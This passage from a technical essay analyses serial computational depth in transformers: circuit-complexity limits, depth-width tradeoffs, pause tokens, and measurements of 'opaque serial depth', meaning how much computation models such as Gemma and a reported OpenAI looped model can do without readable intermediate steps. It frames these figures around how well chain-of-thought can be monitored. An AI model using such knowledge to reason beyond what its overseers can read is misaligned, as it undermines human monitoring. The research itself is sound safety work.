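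Circuit evaluation is also the closest match to a question tree with shared subanswers, such as the definitions task. The difficulty comes entirely from the depth of the circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers that reads a description of any threshold circuit of depth at most d, along with its input, and computes the output. For each level of the circuit, one layer copies each gate's value to its outgoing connections, and the next counts each gate's true inputs and compares the count with the gate's threshold.

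We can prove without relying on a conjecture that a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute at least one function, the permanent, in one pass. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, one for each way of picking an entry from every row so that no two share a column. If the entries are zeros and ones that record which people can do which jobs, the permanent counts the ways to give everyone a different job. Mathematicians have proved that uniform TC0 circuits, in the stricter sense of "uniform", cannot compute it, and the tighter theorem showed that this result applies to transformers. The result is of little use for judging distillation, though, because nobody knows a polynomial-size tree of simple steps that computes the permanent either.

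Nobody has proved that a fixed-depth transformer fails in one pass on any problem that practical trees can solve, though the missing step looks small. If TC0 equals NC1, then for any ε > 0, constant-depth threshold circuits with about n^(1+ε) gates can evaluate formulas of length n. Proving that such circuits need at least n^1.01 gates at every constant depth would therefore separate the classes, but nobody has done so. One obstacle is that the usual kind of lower-bound proof, applied to TC0, would also break cryptographic methods that most experts consider secure.

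### A tree of majority votes

*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) studies knowledge tracing, which means estimating what a student has mastered. In one of its models, concepts form a tree with each concept's prerequisites below it, and a student has mastered a concept if they have mastered most of its prerequisites. With three prerequisites per concept, a tree with d levels has 3ᵈ basic skills at the bottom, and the task is to work out whether the student has mastered the concept at the top. This is about as simple as a question tree can be, because every answer is yes or no and each concept above the bottom level takes a majority vote of three answers.

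Evaluating a majority tree is in NC1, as it is for other trees with short answers and simple nodes. Liu and colleagues stress that the problem may still be in TC0, and that proving otherwise would separate TC0 from NC1. They also point out that a majority vote among a, b and "false" gives "a and b", while a vote among a, b and "true" gives "a or b". We can therefore turn any formula of logarithmic depth into a majority tree of polynomial size by moving the negations down to the inputs and replacing each "and" and "or" with a vote. This makes majority trees as hard as anything in NC1, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number of layers can evaluate them at every depth. The unconditional results that Liu and colleagues cite apply only to circuits without negation, and transformers can use negation.

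Their experiments show what a transformer may learn instead. They trained four-layer networks on trees of three to six levels, with random values at the bottom and only the top answer as the training target. For comparison, they trained another network whose only input was the fraction of basic skills mastered.

| Levels | Basic skills | Transformer | Fraction only | Transformer also trained on every subtree |
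|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 79.7% | 80.0% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 81 | 75.8% | 75.7% | 99.36% |
| 5 | 243 | 70.7% | 70.6% | 77.2% |
| 6 | 729 | 68.4% | 68.3% | 68.7% |

The transformer did no better than the network that ignored the tree. Shuffling the basic skills hardly changed its accuracy, so it had apparently learned to count them and guess from the total. Marking where each subtree ended made no difference by itself. When Liu and colleagues also trained the transformer to give the answer for each subtree, it solved trees of three and four levels almost perfectly, so a lack of layers had not caused its earlier failures at those depths.

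A lack of layers could explain the results at five and six levels. One layer can handle one level of a tree with a known layout, since attention can average the three children of each node, and a network with four layers succeeded at up to four levels. But Liu and colleagues used four layers throughout, and they leave open whether the failure at six levels comes from the network's size, the difficulty of training it, or its architecture. To tell these apart, someone would need to repeat the experiment with more layers and see whether the point of failure moves.

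### What the theorem implies for one model

These limits concern inputs of unbounded length, but a single model can receive only finitely many questions, and some depth-3 circuit could answer them all with a lookup table. TC0 ≠ NC1 therefore does not imply that a particular model fails on a particular list of permutations, even though that circuit would be far too large to build. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers may easily solve the excluded problems when n is small.

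For problems in NC1, "small" inputs could include every input anyone will ever use. Multiplying neighbouring permutations in pairs halves the list each round, so a 50-layer network that completed one round per layer could multiply 2⁵⁰ permutations, which is more than a quadrillion. The networks that Li and colleagues trained fell far short of this, but the theorem does not explain why.

A fixed-depth transformer will probably fail at circuit evaluation much sooner. Suppose a list has 1,000 definitions, each depending on the one before it, with no shortcut. A network with 50 layers would have to resolve an average of 20 definitions per layer. If each layer could resolve only one, the network would fail on any such list with more than 50 definitions.

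The same difference applies to question trees. If balancing works, even a lopsided tree with a million nodes has an equivalent with a depth that is a small multiple of 20, so a network with a realistic number of layers might be able to reproduce it. If branches share subanswers, or if H passes long messages down a chain, the required depth may grow in proportion to the length of the chain, and the network could run out of layers after a few dozen steps.

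## Can a wider network make up for missing layers?

Width can always replace depth, so what matters is how much width is needed. A lookup table can replace any chain of steps with a circuit of depth 3, but for questions of n bits the table may need up to 2ⁿ entries. At 300 bits, or about 38 characters of stored text, there are more possible questions than atoms in the observable universe.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* describes a compromise between the full table and working step by step. Suppose a procedure reads 100 symbols, each 0 or 1, and takes one step per symbol. A network with 10 layers could handle 10 steps per layer, using a table with one entry for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible runs of ten symbols. Five layers would need tables of about a million entries, and two layers would need about 10¹⁵. Halving the number of layers squares the width. Many procedures have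 regularities that let a network use less width, but mathematicians have proved that some functions can't be computed with much less.

### Folding a line

The best-known proof uses a function shaped like a tent:

f(x) = 2x for x from 0 to ½, and f(x) = 2(1 − x) for x from ½ to 1.

The graph of f rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying f to its own output gives two tents side by side, because the inner f goes from 0 to 1 and back, and the outer f produces a full tent in each direction. Each further application doubles the number of straight pieces, so k applications give a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces.

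A deep, narrow network computes this easily. A ReLU unit, the most common type in this literature, takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs σ(z) = max(0, z). We can write f(x) = σ(2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½)), which takes two layers with at most two units each. Stacking k copies takes 2k layers.

A shallow network has trouble because adding width produces linear pieces much more slowly than adding depth. Adding a function with p pieces to one with q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, but feeding one into the other can give as many as p × q. A network with l layers of m ReLU units can therefore produce at most (2m)ˡ pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with the number of units per layer.

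Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used this count to prove a theorem about 2ᵏ evenly spaced points labelled alternately 0 and 1. The sawtooth network labels every point correctly, but any network with l layers of at most 2^((k−3)/l − 1) units each gets at least a sixth of them wrong. For k = 43, the sawtooth network has 86 layers of at most two units each. To get below that error rate, a two-layer network needs more than 524,288 units per layer, a four-layer network more than 512, and an eight-layer network more than 16. These are only lower bounds, but they suggest that making up for almost all the layers with width takes a very large number of units, while making up for fewer might take a manageable number.

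A year later, Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) proved a version of the result for many other kinds of unit, with the error averaged over all inputs instead of selected points. In one example, a network with 16,008 layers and 24,012 units in total computes a function that no ReLU network with 20 layers and about a million units can approximate well.

The sawtooth is hard only because the input arrives as a single real number. If we write a point's position as a binary fraction with k digits, its label is the last digit, and a transformer that received each digit as a separate token could copy it. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that depth brings little or no benefit for the sawtooth if we measure a network's size by the magnitude of its weights instead of the number of units, because the steep teeth make that magnitude grow exponentially with the number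 of folds at any depth.

Even a deep network would probably not learn the sawtooth through distillation, because distillation uses gradient methods. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) cites a proof that if three-layer networks cannot efficiently approximate a function, deeper networks trained by gradient methods probably won't learn it either, and the sawtooth is one such function.

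### One extra layer

*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) proves that going from two layers to three can save exponentially many units. The proof uses a function of points in d dimensions that depends, roughly, only on a point's distance from the origin. A three-layer network can square the coordinates, add them up, and apply any function to the total, with a width polynomial in d. A two-layer network can only add functions that each vary in a single direction, and it needs exponentially many directions to approximate a function that varies equally in all of them.

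This result also depends on a special function and a specially chosen distribution of inputs. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) recounts work by Hsu and others showing that, when inputs are spread evenly over a cube, a two-layer network of polynomial width can approximate any function that does not change too steeply, to any fixed accuracy. So a shallow network may approximate a deep one on most inputs even where matching it exactly would take enormous width.

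For a decade, nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had three or more layers. Safran then proved that for every k ≥ 2, there is a function that k + 1 layers can compute with a width of about d⁴, while k layers need a width of more than 2ᵈ/(2d(k − 1)). However, the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin. For k ≥ 4, proving a similar gap with ordinary inputs and a well-behaved function would settle open problems about threshold circuits, of the same kind that block a proof of TC0 ≠ NC1.

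A result by Krishnan and Mossel, which Safran also describes, uses bits instead of real-valued inputs. They found a function of n bits that a network of constant width can compute in n + 1 layers. A network with r layers of w units can compute it exactly only if wʳ is at least proportional to 2ⁿ. Halving the depth therefore squares the required width, so the table with one entry per run of symbols is close to the best anyone can do here. Their theorem gives no bound for approximate answers.

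### Sixty-four lookups in six rounds

Transformers already have one kind of width, because every layer computes a vector at every position in the text. Suppose each position holds a pointer to another position, and the task is to find where 64 successive lookups from position 1 lead. Suppose the chain begins 1 → 4 → 6 → 2 → 7. In the first round, every position attends to the one it points to and copies that position's pointer. Each pointer now leads two steps ahead, so position 1 points to 6 and position 6 points to 7. In the second round, position 1 attends to position 6 and copies its pointer to 7, which is four steps from the start.

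Each round doubles the distance, so six rounds cover 2⁶ = 64 lookups. The method works only if every position does the same work, since position 1 used a result already computed at position 6. With 1,000 positions this means 6,000 lookups instead of 64, but only six have to happen one after another.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies this question using a task called k-hop induction heads. One hop means finding the previous occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter that followed it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the first hop from the final "a" leads to "b", and the second leads from that "b" to "c". The paper proves that a transformer with one attention head per layer can make k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, with vectors whose length does not grow with k. Eight layers are therefore enough for 64 hops, and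 11 are enough for 1,000.

Trained networks learned much the same method. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters and up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, as the formula predicts, and the attention patterns matched intermediate results from the proof. The relation between layers and hops was the same in wider networks, so in this case extra width did not make up for a missing layer.

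Theory gives a reason to expect this. Sanford and colleagues showed that transformer layers correspond closely to rounds of communication in a computer cluster where no machine has enough memory for the whole input. Researchers who study such clusters conjecture that distinguishing one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points takes rounds proportional to log N. If they are right, a transformer needs layers proportional to log k to make k hops over long inputs, unless its width grows almost as fast as k or faster. One layer could gather the entire input at one position if the vectors were long enough to hold it, but looking up the answer there would again require the giant table.

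Doubling suits the permutation task from Christiano and colleagues but not their definitions task, because a definition such as x := f(y, z) depends on two earlier values, so there is no single pointer to follow.

### Procedures with a small memory

Doubling also works for procedures that read a long input but remember little. A finite automaton is always in one of a fixed set of states, so each symbol it reads can be represented as a table that gives the next state for every current state. A network can combine neighbouring tables in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* proves that a transformer can follow any finite automaton through T symbols this way, using about log T layers and a width that grows as the square of the number of states.

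As with balancing a tree, this takes far more resources when messages are long. Twenty bits of memory, or two or three characters of text, allow about a million states, and the square of that is about a trillion.

Some automata need even fewer layers. A single layer can count the ones in a string and check whether the total is odd. Two layers can track a robot moving left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end. More generally, every "solvable" automaton can be simulated with a number of layers that depends on its number of states but not on T, though the width can grow exponentially or faster with the number of states. An automaton is solvable if it can be built from counters that wrap round and memory cells that can be reset, connected so that information flows one way. The automaton that multiplies permutations of five objects is not solvable.

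In the experiments, transformers with up to 16 layers learned to follow 19 automata through 100 random symbols. The best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy for every automaton, even on permutations of five objects, which Li and colleagues' small networks had failed to learn. The more complicated automata needed more layers, and training was unstable.

On the odd-or-even task, the networks became less accurate when ones were rarer or more common than in training, and much less accurate on longer strings. This is probably because they had learned to count the ones and then judge whether the total was odd or even, which fails for totals that were rare in training. A recurrent network, which updates its state one symbol at a time, stayed 100% accurate. Distillation could produce similar shortcuts even in a model with enough width and depth for an exact solution.

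### When the query comes last

If the network is narrow enough, researchers can prove, without assuming any conjecture, that a fixed number of layers fails on some chains of lookups. The proofs are based on how much information attention can carry.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a simple case. The prompt lists M links between points, with the start and end of each link as separate tokens, and then gives a starting point. The network has to output the end point of the link from there. In a one-layer network, information from the earlier tokens reaches the final position only through attention sums, which carry on the order of Hdp bits for H heads, vectors of length d and p bits per number. The end-point tokens are processed without information about which link will matter, so the sums must in effect carry information about all of them, and Hdp has to grow in proportion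 to M. With a second layer, each end-point token can first pick up its own start point, and the final position can then find the right one.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this kind of argument to any fixed number of layers. Their task is a chain of L lookups in which step ℓ uses both the previous result and a new piece of the query, roughly

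result ℓ = fℓ(query piece ℓ, result ℓ−1).

The prompt lists the function tables in reverse order, with the query at the end. Most language models are decoders, in which attention reaches only backwards, so computation at the table positions can't depend on which query pieces apply. Merging neighbouring tables in advance would therefore require covering every combination of query pieces. The final positions have access to the query, but the lookups there must be done one by one.

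With L + 1 layers, a very narrow decoder can do this. With L layers, every decoder fails if Hdp is at most n^(1/2⁴ᴸ), where n is the number of prompt tokens. Chen and colleagues describe the gap as exponential, but the bound is tiny at realistic lengths. For a million tokens, it is about 2.4 with one layer, where the formula gives n^(1/16), and about 1.06 with two. Any real network is far wider than that, so the theorem shows how the required width grows with n but does not rule out any particular model.

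The bound also depends on attention running in one direction. If every position could attend to the query, about log L layers would be enough. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that the proof needs functions of two arguments, and that a similar bound for plain chains of lookups appears to be open.

Extra layers of linear attention do not help much either. Some recent models save compute by replacing part of their full attention with linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. According to *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026), L − 1 layers of full attention cannot solve the L-step task on long enough inputs, even with 2^(3L²) layers of linear attention after each one (about 134 million for L = 3).

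### Pause tokens

Doubling needs a position for every starting point, and a distilled model may have too few. It receives only the question, perhaps 30 tokens long, while the tree behind the answer may contain thousands of subquestions. Pause tokens, also called filler tokens, are meaningless symbols such as "..." added after the question to supply more positions. Each one gives every layer another vector to compute. But the tokens don't depend on what the model has computed so far, so they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, and they add width without adding serial depth.

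*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers, log precision and polynomially many pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. In the construction, each pause token represents one gate or connection of a circuit, and two transformer layers compute one level of the circuit. Nobody has proved that log-precision transformers without pause tokens solve fewer problems. If each number has only a fixed number of bits, the class is AC0 instead, and transformers without pause tokens provably solve fewer problems, at least when designers may choose a separate network for each input length.

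*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) proves that if the conjecture about rings is true, narrow transformers need a number of layers proportional to log N to solve tasks such as deciding whether a graph is connected, even with polynomially many pause tokens.

London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers to tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Without pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Letting every position attend to the whole string kept accuracy nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and using one pause token per bit did better still. But all of these networks had extra training labels for intermediate results, and none beat chance when trained on the final answer alone. That is a problem for distillation, which in its basic form provides no such labels.

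Results with language models are mixed. London and Kanade cite work by Goyal and others, who trained models from the start with up to 50 pause tokens and improved their scores on questions about common sense and school mathematics. Lanham and others replaced an existing model's written reasoning with dots, and its performance fell. Pause tokens might let a model work on many branches of a question tree at once, but they cannot increase the number of levels it can work through.

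### Deep and wide models of equal size

In practice, designers choose between depth and width with a fixed number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly as L × h², where L is the number of layers and h is the length of the vectors. Halving the number of layers therefore allows vectors only 41% longer, but a table that replaced the missing steps could need the square of the original width.

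Recent comparisons have produced mixed results. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a 36-layer model with a wider 9-layer one. Both have 1.01 billion parameters outside the token embeddings and use the same amount of computation. The deeper model was consistently better, but the report does not establish at what depth the benefit stops.

*The Depth Delusion* (2026), an informal preprint, found the opposite at greater depth:

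| Layers | Vector length | Parameters | Test loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,096 | 6.92 billion | 2.298 |
| 64 | 2,896 | 7.08 billion | 2.417 |

According to the preprint, the extra parameters in the deeper model were not learning, which would make this a failure of training rather than a limit on what 64 layers can compute. The two comparisons could both be right if 9 layers are too few for ordinary text and 64 are more than this training method could use. Test loss is also a poor guide to serial depth because it averages over every token, and most tokens probably do not depend on a long chain of steps. A deeper model could predict the few that do better and still have a higher loss overall.

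## How deep is one forward pass in current models?

Layers are an awkward unit of serial depth, although comparisons of deep and wide models usually count them. A transformer layer performs many operations in sequence, and there is no agreed rule on whether, for example, a normalization step counts as a separate layer. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count elementary operations instead, which lets them quantify the depth of a particular model.

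### Counting gates between readable tokens

Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation with no human-readable intermediate step. They treat everything a model does in answering a prompt as one large circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding them or taking the larger, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The tokens the model reads and writes count as readable, so every path stops when it reaches one. A model that reasons in ordinary text for 10,000 tokens therefore has the same opaque serial depth as one forward pass over the full text.

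Strictly, the measure is the depth of the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function as the network. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a circuit that computes the function and count its levels, which gives an upper bound.

The paper's small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes two levels. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (one level), adds the four products in pairs (two levels) and applies ReLU (one level). The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no ReLU, so it takes three levels. The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

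### The Gemma 3 models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google, at the longest input each model accepts:

| Model | Layers | Longest input (tokens) | Upper bound on depth | Bound per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | about 32,000 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | about 128,000 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | about 128,000 | 8,754 | 182 |
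| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | about 128,000 | 11,662 | 188 |

The smallest model's bound of 4,490 counts levels, not steps of reasoning. In 22 of its 26 layers, each position attends only to the most recent 512 tokens. Each of these layers has 169 levels: 82 for normalization, which only rescales vectors, 57 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward block, and 2 for adding the old vector back in. Many of these levels are just additions, since summing the 1,152 entries of one vector takes 11 levels. A step in a question tree, such as looking up a definition and applying it, would probably need at least one whole layer, so the number of layers is a better guide to how many steps fit.

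For a transformer with L layers, vectors of length D and a text of T tokens, the depth grows as

L(log T + log D).

The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs. Attention sums over T positions, and doubling the text's length adds one more round of pairing to each sum. In Gemma 3 1B, only four layers attend to the whole text, and each has two such sums on its longest path, so doubling the length adds eight levels. Going from 512 tokens to 32,768 increases the depth by 48 levels, or about 1%. Doubling the number of layers would roughly double the depth.

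### Do mixture-of-experts models have less depth?

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates depth bounds automatically and ran it on one such model, which uses about 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters for each token. The program calculated a bound of 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Its bounds for the Gemma models are about 28% higher than those found by hand. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

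But the mixture-of-experts model has only 28 layers, while Gemma 3 12B has 48. Scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,570, which removes roughly two-thirds of the difference. The calculations also used very different text lengths, 512 tokens for the mixture-of-experts model and 128,000 for Gemma, but by the hand-derived formula, shortening Gemma's text to 512 tokens would remove only 128 levels out of 8,754. Gemma's longer vectors and unusually frequent normalization may explain much of the remaining difference.

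A later comparison points the other way. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, used the same program on Gemma 4 and got 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, but 13,750 for a dense one with 31 billion. They explain that the program counts a sorting step that groups tokens by expert for speed and doesn't affect the model's output. Neither comparison shows that using experts changes the depth of a layer.

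### A stricter definition and a slow trend

"Polynomial size" has no clear meaning for a single network, because any number of gates is polynomial in something. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replace it with a limit of 10²⁶ gates. Their version, developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also allows each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values. For a standard transformer with vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, they estimate a depth of about

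L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With 100 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600.

Their more detailed calculation for Gemma 3 1B gives 1,954, less than half the earlier bound of 4,490. The figure is lower because the new circuit merges successive operations into one gate, packs two 16-bit numbers into each 32-bit value, and does most of the normalization in parallel with other work. Depth figures are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same method. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

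Sheffield and colleagues find that depth among open-weight models has grown roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26, so a model needs about 14 times as many active parameters to double its depth. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers continue to divide it between parameters and data in the usual way, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

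The 17,000 figure is also partly misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the deepest models in their comparison, has 61 layers, and each layer runs an iterative normalization procedure twice on just 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 levels, for a total of 12,200, but the procedure has no learned parameters and could hardly carry out any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. By layer count, the model is shallower than GPT-3, which had 96 layers in 2020.

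Distillation changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so a model that learns to do in one forward pass what used to take several written steps has no more depth than before.

### Architectures that avoid the token bottleneck

Other designs can increase depth much faster than adding layers to a standard transformer:

| Architecture | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L(log T + log D) |
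| Recurrent network that must update its state one token at a time | (L + T) log D |
| Looped transformer that repeats the whole pass k times per token | k times the depth of one pass |
| Model that feeds its final vectors back in place of tokens for R steps | R times the depth of one pass |
| Model that stores and reuses unreadable memories | No limit that depends only on L, T and D |

The second row does not apply to every recurrent design. Engineers usually run Mamba one token at a time, but Sheffield and colleagues note that it has an equivalent parallel form, so its depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's.

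DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model based on the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, shows how much depends on what counts as readable. It fills a block of text with random tokens and then revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens along with one vector per position, which is an average of word vectors weighted by how likely the model considers each word. If these vectors are unreadable, all 48 revisions form one opaque path, and Engels and colleagues get an upper bound of 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the vectors are readable, each revision counts separately and the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The sorting step probably inflates all these figures, and the model normally stops after 12 to 16 revisions.)

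To test whether the vectors are readable, Engels and colleagues limited each one to a few words. Keeping only the eight most likely words at each position, or only those with a probability of at least 3%, did not lower the model's benchmark scores. Most of the words that passed the 3% threshold were guesses at the final text or close to it. Many of the eight most likely words were hard to interpret, though often because the model had already given its first choice nearly all the probability. This is fairly good evidence that the vectors are readable in this model, but more training aimed only at correct answers could change how it uses them.

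For distillation, the total number of sequential operations matters more than whether anyone can read the intermediate steps. DiffusionGemma can run up to 48 passes in sequence before finalizing an answer, while a standard transformer that must answer with its first token runs only one.

### "Within a factor of two of GPT-4"

The depth of closed models became a public issue in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly before emitting a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, describes safety researchers' alarm and the response from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wrote on X that the computation graphs of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, have a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4".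 *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the statement and his reason for making it, which was to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

*The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains what such a claim means in layers. If a four-layer network runs its second and third layers three times, data pass through eight layers, as in an ordinary eight-layer model. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count. If it were 120, as the essay supposes for illustration, Pachocki's statement would put Astra's depth at up to 240 layers.

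The statement also doesn't specify how much deeper Astra is than the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep. At the rate the researchers project for ordinary transformers, depth would take years to double. But if each dependent step takes at least one layer, even a model three times as deep would have far too few layers for a chain of thousands of steps.

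### How much of the depth models use

A model may not make full use of its layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. Layers in the second half of each network contributed much less than those in the first half, and skipping them had a much smaller effect on later computation. They found no evidence that models used more of their depth to combine intermediate results on questions that required more hops. They also trained linear maps from a shallower model's internal vectors to a deeper model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more layers.

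These models learned mostly from ordinary text, in which few tokens depend on a long chain of steps. The small transformers that Sanford and colleagues trained on chains of lookups did use their extra layers, so distillation on questions that require depth might teach a large model to do the same. Without such training, a 60-layer model may perform far fewer than 60 sequential steps.

More recent results suggest that a model's depth is a poor guide to what it can do without writing out its reasoning. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) tested OpenAI models with written reasoning suppressed and estimated the task length at which each succeeded half the time. Astra's task length was about seven times GPT-4's and four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best. Sol's was therefore less than twice GPT-4's, so most of the gain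 came with Astra.

MBaert argues that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is therefore not a good proxy for this ability. One possible reason is that a looped model might let later positions read vectors that earlier positions produced in their final loops. A chain of computation could then run from position to position without passing through a token, and its length would grow with the text. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra works this way, and one person's test cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of better training. For example, a model trained to use more of its layers would also improve without becoming deeper.

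### Seventeen rounds or 131,072 steps

Repeated doubling can follow a chain of 131,072 (2¹⁷) lookups in 17 rounds, which take 19 of Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers. If a computation with the same number of steps had no shortcut, each of the 62 layers would have to complete more than 2,100 steps.

One pass through Gemma 3 27B amounts to at most 11,662 levels of simple gates, so it cannot compute any function whose reasonably sized circuits all need at least 131,072 levels. But nobody has proved that any practical question tree computes such a function.

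## What do written reasoning steps add, and how many are needed?

Writing tokens before the answer lets a model carry results from its last layer back to its first. Suppose the model has to multiply a long list of permutations of five objects. In one pass it multiplies the first two and writes down the product. In the next pass it reads that product, multiplies it by the third permutation and writes the result. Each pass does only one multiplication, so a shallow network can multiply a list of any length if it writes one product per entry.

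A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys only 17 bits, while the vector behind it may contain thousands of numbers. One token is enough to record a product of permutations, which has only 120 possible values, but if the intermediate result is a page of text, the model has to write out the whole page.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, if the transformer writes T tokens. The transformer needs only a fixed number of bits for each number, and the length of its vectors needs to grow only as log n, which is enough to give every position its own label.

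In the construction, the model writes the value of one gate at a time, with every gate coming after its inputs. Each position has a fixed label that holds its own number, the type of the next gate and the numbers of that gate's inputs. Attention fetches the input values, the feed-forward block applies AND, OR or NOT, and the model writes the resulting 0 or 1.

For the circuit "x₂ and not x₁", the prompt is 0 1 when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. The label at position 2 holds "NOT, input 1", so the model fetches the 0 and writes 1. The label at position 3 holds "AND, inputs 2 and 3". Both values are 1, so the model writes the answer, 1. A circuit a million levels deep would need no more layers than this one, because each value the model writes becomes an input that later steps can read directly, without recomputing it.

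The number of tokens matches the circuit's size, not its depth. A model that adds eight numbers and writes one sum at a time needs seven steps, whether it follows the chain or the balanced tree. Making a computation shallower therefore doesn't shorten this kind of transcript.

### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

The labels in this construction describe one particular circuit, so each input length needs its own network. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied a single network that handles every length. They found that its power depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length n of the input:

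| Tokens before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last two rows rest on a simulation of a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. Each token records what the machine writes and which way it moves. To read the current cell, the model has to add up all the moves so far and then find the last token that recorded a write to that cell. But attention computes averages, so a total of 3 appears as 3/5 at position 5 and as 3/8 at position 8. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by normalizing a short vector built from the average and 1/i at each position i, which gives the same result at both positions.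 The simulation needs slightly non-standard normalization and attention, but the upper limits in the table also hold for ordinary transformers.

Li and colleagues explain why a logarithmic chain adds so little. Suppose the model writes 20 tokens, each of them 0 or 1. There are about a million possible chains, and a circuit can check them all at once by testing whether the network would produce each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and it contains the answer. A chain of c log n such tokens has nᶜ candidates, which is still polynomial, and checking them adds only a fixed number of levels. So if one pass can solve only problems in TC0, a model that writes logarithmically many tokens can still solve only problems in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't identify a concrete problem on which so few steps would help.

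Both results are about growth as the input gets longer. But in a real 50-layer model, writing 20 tokens before the answer means 21 passes and up to 1,050 layers of dependent computation, which could make a large difference on questions of ordinary length.

### Shallow networks with and without a chain

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers of various depths on problems that seem to need serial work. Some networks learned to give only the answer, while others learned to write out the intermediate results first. A third group had to predict the same intermediate results but could not read them back, so they got the extra information without the extra depth.

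On permutation products, networks that could not read back their results mostly did no better than guessing, while those that wrote a chain solved the task once they had more than a few layers. In iterated squaring, the network starts with a number r, squares it n times and keeps the remainder after division by p. One layer was enough for this task with a chain. For circuit evaluation, the chain gave each gate's type, its two input values and its output. The chain beat both alternatives on all three tasks, by the most in the shallowest networks, even though a chain counted as correct only if the network predicted every token in it.

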